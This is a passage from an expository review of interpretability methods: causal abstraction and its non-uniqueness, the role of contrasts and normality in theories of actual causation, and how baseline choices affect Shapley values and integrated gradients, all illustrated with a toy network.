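Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use And-Or-And in its second layer and another to use And-Or, so that they knew the right answer for each. With identity and linear maps, And-Or-And scored perfectly in the first network and And-Or scored about 0.75. In the second network, And-Or scored perfectly and And-Or-And scored about 0.65. With nonlinear maps, the difference between the scores almost disappeared in the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly in the second. A researcher using only nonlinear maps could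 not have known whether the intermediate causes were redundant or individually necessary.

Méloux and colleagues found the same lack of uniqueness more widely. In their experiments, several algorithms could align with one network, and one algorithm could align with several subspaces of the network's activations. Where-then-what methods, which first find a circuit and then interpret it, had similar problems. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique.

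Some of this variety is harmless. If we add a layer before H in the toy network to copy A and B, U fits the copy of A perfectly and V fits H perfectly. The two algorithms describe different stages of one computation, and a larger algorithm could include both variables. Even so, at A = B = 1, V is a but-for cause of the output and U is not, so anyone making a causal claim about the network has to specify which variable they mean.

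### Comparing interpretations through equivalence

A researcher may only need to know whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine this without first identifying an algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for an interpretation to be correct.

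One method tests whether two networks share an interpretation. It makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then measures how often a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same network than to those of a variant of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, this should happen about half the time, giving a score, called congruity, near 1. If it always happens, congruity is 0.

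Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They built transformers by hand to carry out six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

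Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use similar circuits but that circuits differ between the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to one many times larger. A few pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high congruity, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

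The method avoids choosing an algorithm but still depends on other choices. Researchers must decide which components are outside the circuit before changing them, and for the language models they relied on earlier circuit studies. The similarity measure also favours linear representations, because it is based on how well a linear transformation can convert one network's activations into another's. High congruity does not reveal which variables the two networks share, so it cannot by itself support a claim that one of those variables caused an output.

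### Limiting what the map can do

One response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps. Their experiment with two known algorithms supports this, since identity and linear maps identified the right one. But limiting the map also assumes something about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues cite work on recurrent networks that store sequences in a nonlinear form, which a rotation could miss. They suggest using a linear map when there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise trading off the map's accuracy against its complexity. They know of no principled way to set that trade-off. Researchers had the same problem with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

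Even a rotation can fit the wrong algorithm. This cannot happen in the second adding network when its only unused unit is h₃ = b, but it can if the network instead has two unused units, equal to √2·b and √2·c. Patching along the direction (4, 2, √2, −√2) in the four hidden units then gives the output that "add a and b first" predicts for every pair of inputs. With the inputs used above, h₁ goes from 1 to 5 and h₂ from 5 to 7, for a total of 12. The dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues centres on directions that mix used and unused activity in this way. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps applied to language models sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can learn part of the task too.

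Another response is to test the map on inputs it was not trained on, but the result depends on how different those inputs are. Sutter and colleagues always used separate test examples, and the random language models still scored 100% because the same names appeared in training and testing. When the test used different names, they found no alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model, even with a nonlinear map. For the trained model, the nonlinear map remained perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

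This is the best evidence that nonlinear maps can be informative, though it comes from one task and one model size. It distinguishes a network that has learned the task from one that has not, but it does not show that new inputs would distinguish two algorithms that both solve the task. In the And-Or and And-Or-And experiment, the nonlinear maps fitted both algorithms on test examples, but those examples came from the same distribution as the training examples. A harder test might have given a different result.

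A researcher can also fix the map before testing the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues did this in their handwritten network, choosing the neurons for each variable when they set the weights. Because a fixed map cannot be adjusted to fit the algorithm's answers, a high score is a successful prediction rather than the result of a search. Fixing the map first also best matches their view that experiments should be able to refute a choice of features.

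In a trained network, however, the researcher has to find the map. If they try every layer and many sets of neurons and report the best, the map was not fixed beforehand, however simple it is. The identity maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments involved such a search. A practical compromise is to learn the map on one set of inputs, freeze it, and test it on inputs with new names or sentence structures. Running the same procedure on a rival algorithm and on a copy of the network with random weights would show how much of the score could come from the search alone.

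## Alternative values, contrasts and normality

After choosing the variables, a researcher must also choose an alternative value to compare with each variable's actual value. In the toy network, Y = min(1, A + B), neither input is a but-for cause of Y = 1 when A = B = 1, because setting A to 0 leaves Y at 1. But this result depends on 0 being the lowest value an input can take. If inputs can be negative, setting A to −1 gives Y = min(1, −1 + 1) = 0. The but-for test requires only that some other value would change the outcome, so A = 1 and B = 1 now both pass, even though the equations and actual values haven't changed.

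### What a variable's range leaves out

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a case from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer in which a major and a sergeant both order some soldiers to march, and the soldiers march. When orders conflict, the soldiers obey the higher-ranking officer. Suppose the model has a variable M for the major's order and S for the sergeant's, each equal to 1 for an order to march and 0 for no order. The soldiers then march if max(M, S) = 1, which is the same equation as the toy network's. This model cannot express the rule about conflicting orders, because "march" is the only order it contains. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a third value, 2, for any other order. The soldiers march if M = 1 and S = 2, but not if M = 2 and S = 1.

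The third value also changes the list of causes. With two values, the two orders are a joint cause under the modified definition. With three, the major's order is a but-for cause, since the soldiers would not have marched if the major had ordered something else. The sergeant's order is no longer part of any cause. No other order from the sergeant would have made a difference, and the pair of orders is not minimal because the major's order is a cause by itself. Under the 2005 definition, both orders are causes in either model, because that definition allows a witness in which the major is silent.

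The number of values a variable needs depends on the rest of the model. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a stuck door opens only if someone gives it a solid push, so two values are enough, "solid push" and "no solid push". If the house also has an alarm that any push sets off, the variable needs a third value for a gentle push. Some values also presuppose others. If a model records whether Jones died just before his 80th birthday or lived on, neither value applies to a world in which he was never born, so the model cannot support the claim that his birth caused his death.

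### Causation as a contrast

Contrastive accounts include alternatives in the causal claim itself. Schaffer's version, which Weber and De Bal quote in a paper on causation in genetics and physics, is "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of alternatives. *The Metaphysics of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also describes a version based on Hitchcock's work that includes a contrast only for the cause.

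In the soldiers' case, the major's order to march made no difference compared with his saying nothing, because the sergeant's order was enough, but it did make a difference compared with his ordering them to halt. Schaffer regarded the case as a kind of preemption, but Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, finds little reason to do so once the contrasts are explicit.

The toy network gives a different result for each contrast. B stays at 1 throughout this table.

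| Alternative value of A | Y | Contrastive claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | A = 1 rather than 0.9 made no difference |
| 0 | 1 | A = 1 rather than 0 made no difference |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | A = 1 rather than −0.5 caused Y = 1 rather than 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | A = 1 rather than −1 caused Y = 1 rather than 0 |

All four claims are true together.

One objection is that people usually make causal claims without stating a contrast. They say that the match caused the fire, and do not add "rather than an unlit match". Schaffer answers that the context of the conversation supplies the contrast. Other philosophers agree that alternatives matter but think the circumstances of the cause and effect determine them, so that causation is still a relation between two things. This second view is hard to apply to a network, because its weights give no reason to compare A with 0 rather than −1. The objection is also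 weaker for patching experiments, because nobody can patch a component without choosing a replacement value. Every patching result therefore has a contrast, even if the published claim leaves it out.

### McDonald's argument for relativism

Using variables with several values does not by itself make causation relative to alternatives. McDonald's *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* explains that if an event counts as a cause whenever it is one in at least one suitable model, the alternatives help to show that the event is a cause but are not part of the conclusion. McDonald argues that the conclusion must include them.

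Her main example is a pigeon called Alice, who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. Alice sees a scarlet chip and pecks at it. A model with one variable for whether the chip is red and another for whether Alice pecks implies that she would peck if the chip were red. This is true if we hold the factory's products fixed, because then any red chip is scarlet, but false if the chip could have been another shade of red. The model's accuracy therefore depends on which possibilities we consider. If one suitable model is enough to establish causation, the chip's being red caused the peck without qualification, which seems too general.

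Stranger causes arise in the same way. The Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water a plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is open and biscuits are available only from 12:00 to 12:15, and the tearoom is at least twenty minutes away from the greenhouse. If these facts stay fixed, the prince cannot do both, so a model can treat eating biscuits and watering the plant as the two values of one variable. Eating biscuits is then a cause of the wilting. If the biscuits give him a stomach ache, his failure to water the plant is also a cause of the stomach ache.

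Considering every possibility at once would not help, partly because some systems have no single model that covers every possibility. For example, a cylinder of gas might have a piston that can be locked in place. When the piston is locked, its position determines the volume of the gas, which affects the pressure. When it is free, the pressure affects the volume, which determines the piston's position, so unlocking the piston reverses some of the model's arrows.

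Second, almost everything would become a direct cause of almost everything later. McDonald imagines a car parked near Seattle in 1932. It is physically possible, though wildly unlikely, for the car to have instead travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan and killed the first person with Covid-19 before the virus spread. If that possibility counts, parking the car was a direct cause of the pandemic.

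A researcher can overwrite an activation with any number, and a large enough number in almost any component that feeds into the output will probably change the answer. If every alternative value is allowed, almost every component is a cause of almost every output.

McDonald rejects allowing only serious possibilities, because a standard of seriousness that matches people's causal judgments would depend partly on their interests. She concludes that causation itself, not just a model's accuracy, is relative to a modal profile. The chip's being red caused the peck given the colours the factory makes, but not given every physically possible colour.

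On this view, an ordinary causal claim is incomplete until the context supplies a profile. This is also how McDonald answers the objection that such claims name no contrast. The profile includes background facts, such as the greenhouse's opening hours, as well as alternatives to the cause and effect. There is no single correct list of causes, but once the profile is fixed, the list does not depend on what anyone thinks. A causal claim about a network can therefore be objective if it specifies its baseline, but the researcher still has to choose that baseline without help from this view.

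### Poison, antidote and the normality ordering

Halpern and Hitchcock offer a way to narrow down the alternatives. In their motivating example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Did the antidote cause the victim's survival?

Let N = 1 if the assassin adds no poison, G = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V = 1 if the victim survives. The victim dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so V = max(N, G). The forest fire that either lightning or a match could start has the same equation, and both inputs are 1 in both cases. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of survival, with N = 0 as the witness, just as the match is a cause of the fire. It seems reasonable to call the match a cause, but Halpern and Hitchcock think most people would not call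 the antidote one. No definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can give different answers in the two cases.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) therefore adds a normality ordering of the kind Halpern later used to stop verdicts from alternating. A witness then counts only if the complete state, or "world", it produces is at least as normal as the actual one. This restriction follows an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that people imagining how an event could have been avoided tend to change its unusual features rather than its routine ones. For example, someone who leaves work at the usual time but gets home late because of heavy traffic will blame the traffic, not the departure time.

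Whether something counts as a cause can depend on exactly how worlds are ranked by normality. In their 2010 paper, Halpern and Hitchcock gave rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with one of them, and rank 2 to worlds with both, where a higher rank is less normal. They concluded that the antidote was not a cause, but this ranking does not support that conclusion, because the actual world has only the antidote and the witness world has only the poison. Both therefore have rank 1, and the witness is allowed.

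The 2013 version fixes this by letting some worlds be incomparable in normality. Typically, nobody puts poison or an antidote in coffee. The actual world is unusual in one respect and the witness world in another, so the two are incomparable. This rules out the witness, so the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's restraint has the same witness, so it is not a cause either, which Halpern and Hitchcock do not find especially counterintuitive.

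Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest solving the problem by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. The variable's actual value is 0, so the antidote fails check (b) for the same reason as Billy's throw. They call this solution "arguably preferable", and Halpern also uses it. This weakens the poison case as evidence for a normality ordering.

Experiments give more direct evidence. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told people about a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Assistants were allowed to take pens, but professors were not. The problem would not have happened if either person had not taken a pen, so both actions are but-for causes. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant.

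Halpern and Hitchcock explain this difference by ranking causes according to their most normal witness. The professor's witness is a world in which the professor obeys the rule, which is more normal than a world in which the assistant gives up a permitted pen. When other researchers repeated the study on a scale from 1 to 7, the professor was rated 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. When the professor was also allowed to take a pen, the professor was rated 3.0 and the assistant 3.53. The assistant's rating rose even though the assistant did nothing different, which suggests that people partly judge causes by comparing them with each other.

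### The ordering in the toy network

If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, A = 1 and B = 1 have the same single witness state, A = B = 0, under the 2005 definition. Whether the inputs are causes therefore depends on how normal that state is compared with A = B = 1.

| Typical inputs | A = B = 0 compared with the actual state | Are A = 1 and B = 1 causes? |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | More normal | Yes, both |
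| A = 1, B = 0 | Incomparable | No, neither |
| A = 1, B = 1 | Less normal | No, neither |

The middle row has the same structure as the poison case, where A is the absence of poison and B is the antidote. The modified definition's joint cause, A = B = 1, also disappears in the last two rows because it relies on the same state.

In those two rows, even H = 0 is no longer a cause, although it passes the but-for test. Y is 0 only in states where H is 1, and in those states either both inputs are 0 or H has a value that its equation would not give it, which Halpern and Hitchcock treat as atypical. None of these states is at least as normal as the actual one, so nothing in the network caused Y = 1.

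Halpern and Hitchcock report a referee's worry that their account prevents a typical event from being a cause if its absence would be atypical. They reply that the equations already record every dependence impartially, and that the purpose of actual causation is to be selective. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Hitchcock and Knobe make the related argument that people use the concept of actual causation mainly to find out what to correct.

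That purpose suits a researcher who wants to know why a model made an unusual mistake, but it is a poor fit for much of circuit research, which tries to explain how a model gets ordinary cases right. If a component's normal state produces the right answer, the ordering can exclude that component as a cause because it is working as usual.

### Who decides what is normal?

Halpern and Hitchcock raise a broader worry that a modeller can defeat any claim of actual causation by choosing an ordering in which the actual world is more normal than every witness. They reply that people can give reasons for and against an ordering. They list several kinds of norm that affect causal judgments: how often something happens, what is morally right, what an institution's policies allow, and how an organ or machine part is supposed to work.

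The law also provides standards. For example, a seat belt that breaks in a crash could count as a cause of a death if it was weaker than the law required, but not if it met the standard and broke under extreme force. Halpern and Hitchcock do not expect such reasons to single out one correct ordering. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they accept that normality makes actual causation partly subjective, but say the equations remain an objective core.

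McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, objects that the norms can conflict. The same act may be common but wrong, or common in one group and rare in another, and people have to decide which norm matters. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) likewise notes that the ordering puts statistical and normative judgments on one scale. McDonald thinks the experiments show only that norms guide which possibilities people pay attention to. The assistant's taking a pen is still a cause relative to the possibility that the assistant leaves it, even if few people think of that possibility. This gives researchers a reason to separate the measured effect, which the baseline and the equations determine, from the argument that the baseline is sensible.

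Some of these norms could not apply to a baseline in a network. Moral norms and institutional policies apply to what people do, so they could make one prompt a more normal comparison than another, for instance if a user broke a developer's rules to get a harmful answer. But it makes no sense to say that a neuron morally ought to be at 0 rather than 3, and no policy assigns it a value.

Norms of proper functioning apply most clearly to a network's output, because developers want the network to answer correctly. It is less clear whether they apply to its parts. Nobody decided what head 9.6 of GPT-2 small should do, the way a designer decides what a spark plug should do. Training arguably gave the head a function, much as evolution gave one to the heart. But a researcher would have to know that function before using it to choose a baseline, and experiments are often run to discover it.

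Statistical norms are the easiest to apply, since anyone with the model can measure how often a component takes a given value, but the result depends on the text used. Every indirect object identification prompt repeats a name, so on that task it is normal for the duplicate-token heads to signal a repetition. The three-name prompts that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline would therefore be less normal than the originals on that task, but more normal in a collection of text where names seldom repeat.

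The ordering ranks complete states, so choosing a typical value for each component is also not enough. Suppose the toy network's inputs always agree and are 1 half of the time. Then 0 is a common value for A, but an experimenter who changes only A from 1 to 0 creates the state A = 0 and B = 1, which never occurs naturally.

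## Baselines in Shapley values and integrated gradients

Feature attribution methods routinely create inputs that never occur naturally. Shapley attribution, for example, mixes actual feature values with substitutes. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing the substitutes, and different rules can give different attribution scores for the same network and input.

### The Shapley formula and its value function

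The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In feature attribution, the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The value function, v(S), gives the model's output when only the features in S are present. The last bracket is the change in output when i joins S, and the fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, the score of A is

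φ(A) = ½ [ v(A) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(A, B) − v(B) ].

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that only the Shapley formula has in combination. The scores add up to the total change in output. Two features that make the same difference to every set get equal scores, and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. The scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores.

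These properties do not determine v itself. A team can play without one of its members, but a network needs a number for every input, so "the output without A" has no meaning until someone defines it. There are three common definitions:

- Fixed baseline: absent features take their values from one chosen input, such as all zeros.
- Marginal: absent features take values drawn from the data without regard to the features that are present, and v is the average output.
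- Conditional: absent features take values drawn only from cases that match the actual values of the present features, and v is again the average output.

In the toy network, Y = min(1, A + B) with A = B = 1. With a fixed baseline of (0, 0), A adds 1 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/2. B has the same value by symmetry. With n such inputs, each would get 1/n, which equals its degree of responsibility.

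The two measures differ for max(0, A + B − 1), the network that needs both inputs. Each input adds 0 if it enters first and 1 if it enters second, so the Shapley scores are still 1/2 each, but each input has responsibility 1. The Shapley scores therefore don't show whether losing one input would reduce the output to 0.

With both inputs absent, meaning set to the baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the toy network already outputs 1. The output stays at 1 as the inputs change to their actual values. Both scores are zero because there is no difference in output to divide between the inputs.

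*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues against a fixed baseline because a single input can be an arbitrary reference, and calls the average output more intuitive. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) find being able to choose the baseline useful. For example, a rejected loan applicant can get a diploma but cannot become younger. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets a score of zero. Like the contrastive claims in the previous section, the explanation then answers a particular question, in this case one about only the things the applicant could change.

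### A feature the model does not use

The marginal and conditional versions agree if the features are statistically independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a simple case to show how they can differ when the features are dependent. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The input to explain is (1, 1).

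With no features present, the average output is 1/2 under either version. With x₁ present, it is 1. The versions differ when only x₂ is present. The marginal version draws x₁ without regard to x₂, so the average stays at 1/2. The conditional version uses only cases with x₂ = 1, in which x₁ is also 1, so the average is 1. The scores are therefore

- marginal: φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 1/2, and φ₂ = 0
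- conditional: φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4, and φ₂ = 1/4 by the same calculation.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional version is wrong for explaining a model. They distinguish a feature of a person or object from the corresponding input to the algorithm. Typing a different age into a loan form changes an input without changing the applicant's age. Intervening on some inputs leaves the others with their usual distribution. The marginal version assumes this, so it is often called "interventional".

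The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined the value function v with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Other researchers then looked for better approximations to the conditional averages. Janzing and colleagues argued instead that the marginal averages were already the right quantity.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of the ten available features, but the conditional version of Shapley values also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model relies on a forbidden feature.

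They also point out a problem with estimating conditional averages directly from the data. If no two patients share a value on any feature, fixing one feature leaves only the patient being explained. Whichever feature enters first then gets the whole difference, so all ten features get equal scores whatever the model computes. Counting patients with similar values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be.

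### The objection to impossible inputs

Aas and colleagues instead ask what output one would expect from the model, knowing only some of the features. The conditional average is the answer that minimizes squared error. They argue that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations when features are strongly related, even for a linear model.

The marginal version also runs the model on combinations of feature values that cannot exist. In census data, for example, it can combine "never married" with "husband" (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019, *Asymmetric Shapley values*). The model had no such cases in its training data, so its output for them may mean little.

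Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) showed in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal Shapley values can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original in 98.5% of cases. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar.

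For example, replacing the model f = x₁ with g = x₂ leaves the output unchanged on every input in the data. The marginal scores change from (1/2, 0) to (0, 1/2), while the conditional scores remain 1/4 each. If x₁ is sex and x₂ is a perfect stand-in for it, g treats men and women exactly as f did, but the marginal score for sex is now zero. That score correctly implies that changing only the sex input would not change g's output, but it does not imply that g treats the sexes alike.

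Researchers who compare marginal and conditional Shapley values often define the correct answer in a way that favors one of them. Janzing and colleagues tested both on linear models and took a feature's correct score to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal Shapley values equal this product for any linear model, so they were bound to do well. Aas and colleagues treated the conditional values as the true ones when they measured the accuracy of their approximations.

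Frye and colleagues ran an outlier test with a more independent standard. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from some noise. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest. A detector found the outliers with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation had to give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal Shapley values failed for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional Shapley values failed much less often.

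The marginal version failed because mixing features from two ordinary cases often produced an outlier, so the detector was already responding to an outlier before any of the five unusual features were added. Impossible inputs can therefore distort scores even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

Conditional scores are good for measuring what information a feature carries. In another experiment, Frye and colleagues predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, most of them about other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The original model's conditional scores matched these gains, but its marginal scores did not.

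Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the causal claim is about the network itself. If f = x₁, the output does not depend on x₂ in the structural equations, so x₂ cannot be a cause of it. But a marginal score averages over many interventions, some of which create states that a normality ordering would exclude.

### Causal knowledge about the features

Some methods also account for how the features affect each other outside the model. Frye, Rowat and Feige introduced asymmetric Shapley values, which drop the rule that equally informative features get equal scores. These values use conditional averages but include only the orders in which known causes enter before their effects.

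In their census experiment, age, sex, race and native country entered before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley score but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts several of the features that entered after it. The asymmetric score measures how much information sex gives about the output before those features are known.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the feature orderings but changes the value function. Absent features take the values they would have if someone intervened on the present ones in the real world. If education affects occupation, setting education also changes the distribution of occupation. The resulting values measure a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effects through other features.

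The table applies each version to f = x₁ at (1, 1).

| Version | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Asymmetric, x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | 1/2 |
| Causal, x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal, x₂ causes x₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, both have a common cause | 1/2 | 0 |

If x₂ causes x₁, the asymmetric version gives the whole score to x₂, even though the model ignores it. This is reasonable for tracing where the output ultimately came from, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which inputs the model uses.

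The word "interventional" can be confusing because Janzing and colleagues use it for interventions on a model's inputs, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for absent features that follow the causal structure of the data. If f = x₁ and x₂ causes x₁, x₂ gets a score of 0 under the first meaning and 1/4 under the second.

These methods also require information that the model does not contain. Users of the *shapr* package (2025) must supply at least a partial causal order of the features. For causal Shapley values, they must also specify which groups of features are confounded, for example by a hidden common cause.

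Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that when a cause always enters before its effects, it gets no credit for gains that require both. For example, in the network max(0, A + B − 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), A gets 0 and B gets 1 if A always enters first. In the toy network, the same order gives 1 to A and 0 to B. Sun and colleagues instead score the causal links between features, which requires a causal graph.

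### Splitting and merging features

Shapley scores also depend on what counts as one feature. Suppose two sensors, B₁ and B₂, determine B in the toy network. A and both sensors are on, and all the baseline values are 0. If B is 1 only when both sensors are on, A adds 1 to the output in four of the six orders and nothing in the two where both sensors enter before it. A then gets 2/3 and each sensor gets 1/6. If either sensor is enough to make B equal to 1, whichever of the three features enters first adds 1, so each gets 1/3.

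A's score is therefore 1/2, 2/3 or 1/3, although its own role in the network has not changed. Researchers make a similar choice when they treat a three-token name as one feature or three.

Merging features can also change their scores. Sundararajan and Najmi consider x₁ × x₂ × x₃ with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zeros. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. Deep SHAP is a fast method that works through a network layer by layer. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, Deep SHAP gives 1/2 to x₃ and 1/4 each to x₁ and x₂. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets 1/2 instead. Deep SHAP can therefore give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

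Aas and colleagues propose scoring strongly related features separately and then combining the scores. In this example, adding the scores of x₁ and x₂ gives 2/3, but treating them as a single feature from the start gives 1/2. A report of grouped scores should therefore specify whether the features were grouped before or after scoring.

### Integrated gradients

Features can also be split into ever smaller steps. Suppose each feature consists of m parts, each of which moves it 1/m of the way from its baseline to its actual value. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, for a smooth function, the Shapley scores of these parts add up to another well-known attribution as m grows. This is integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced. For input x and baseline x′, the score of feature i is

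IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. The derivative is the rate at which the output responds to feature i at each point, and the integral is the average of these rates. Multiplying this average by the total change in the feature gives the feature's score. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a computer averages over a finite number of points, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 are enough to get within 5% of the integral.

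The toy network shows why the path is useful. At A = B = 1 the output has reached its ceiling, so its derivative with respect to each input is zero. But along the path from (0, 0), the derivative is 1 until the inputs add up to 1 at the halfway point, so each input gets an attribution of 1/2. The next table compares integrated gradients with fixed-baseline Shapley values.

| Baseline (A, B) | Y at the baseline | Shapley scores (A, B) | Integrated gradients (A, B) |
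|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The methods divide the same total differently in the second row because A is twice as far from its baseline as B. The difference is larger for min(x₁, x₂) at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, where integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₂ because it is the smaller value along the whole path. Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for this case, but their formula gives 1/2 each, since the minimum stays at 0 until both features have changed from 0 to their input values.

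The 2017 paper argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims, and proves that the method is unique under four different sets of conditions. These results concern how to divide the difference in the model's output between an input and its baseline, so they do not help a researcher choose the baseline.

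### Black pixels and other baselines

If a feature equals its baseline value, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero, so the feature's score is zero too. This happens to B in the last row of the table. An early recommendation for images was a black baseline, which gives every black pixel a score of zero. If a classifier recognizes a penguin partly by its black back, integrated gradients with this baseline cannot show it. A white baseline has the same problem with the penguin's white front. Fixed-baseline Shapley values share this limitation, because replacing a value with an identical one changes nothing.

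*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* called the choice of baseline an open research question in 2019. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee later compared common choices for images. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe this work and later alternatives in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and they find a weakness in each choice. The average of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey, which is an unusual image. Starting from a blurred copy and gradually sharpening it avoids the problem with black pixels, but the scores no longer add up pixel by pixel.

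Another option is to set each pixel's baseline as far as possible from its actual value, so that no pixel equals its baseline. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) objects that this baseline is correlated with the data, which makes the explanations incoherent, and that the user cannot choose the model's output at the baseline. But choosing that output would not determine the scores. In the toy network, the baselines (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) all give Y = 0.5, yet integrated gradients gives a different pair of scores for each.

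Expected gradients averages the scores over baselines drawn from the training data instead of using a single baseline. A black pixel can then get credit from comparisons with images that are lighter at that point. In the toy network, suppose the four inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. Only (0, 0) gives a lower output than the actual input, so A and B each get 1/2 from that comparison and 0 from the other three, for an average of 1/8. The researcher still has to choose the dataset, and in this example a larger share of (0, 0) would raise both scores.

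### Disagreement and impossibility

Methods that make these choices differently often disagree in practice. Krishna and colleagues compared how six attribution methods ranked the features behind the same prediction, across four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This disagreement does not show that any method was computed incorrectly, since every row in the table for f = x₁ is correct for its own value function.

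Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what can be inferred from the scores even when there is no disagreement. Their theorem covers methods that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). Both Shapley values and integrated gradients can meet these conditions. The set of possible models must also be moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, using the scores to infer how a model behaves near an input may be no better than guessing.

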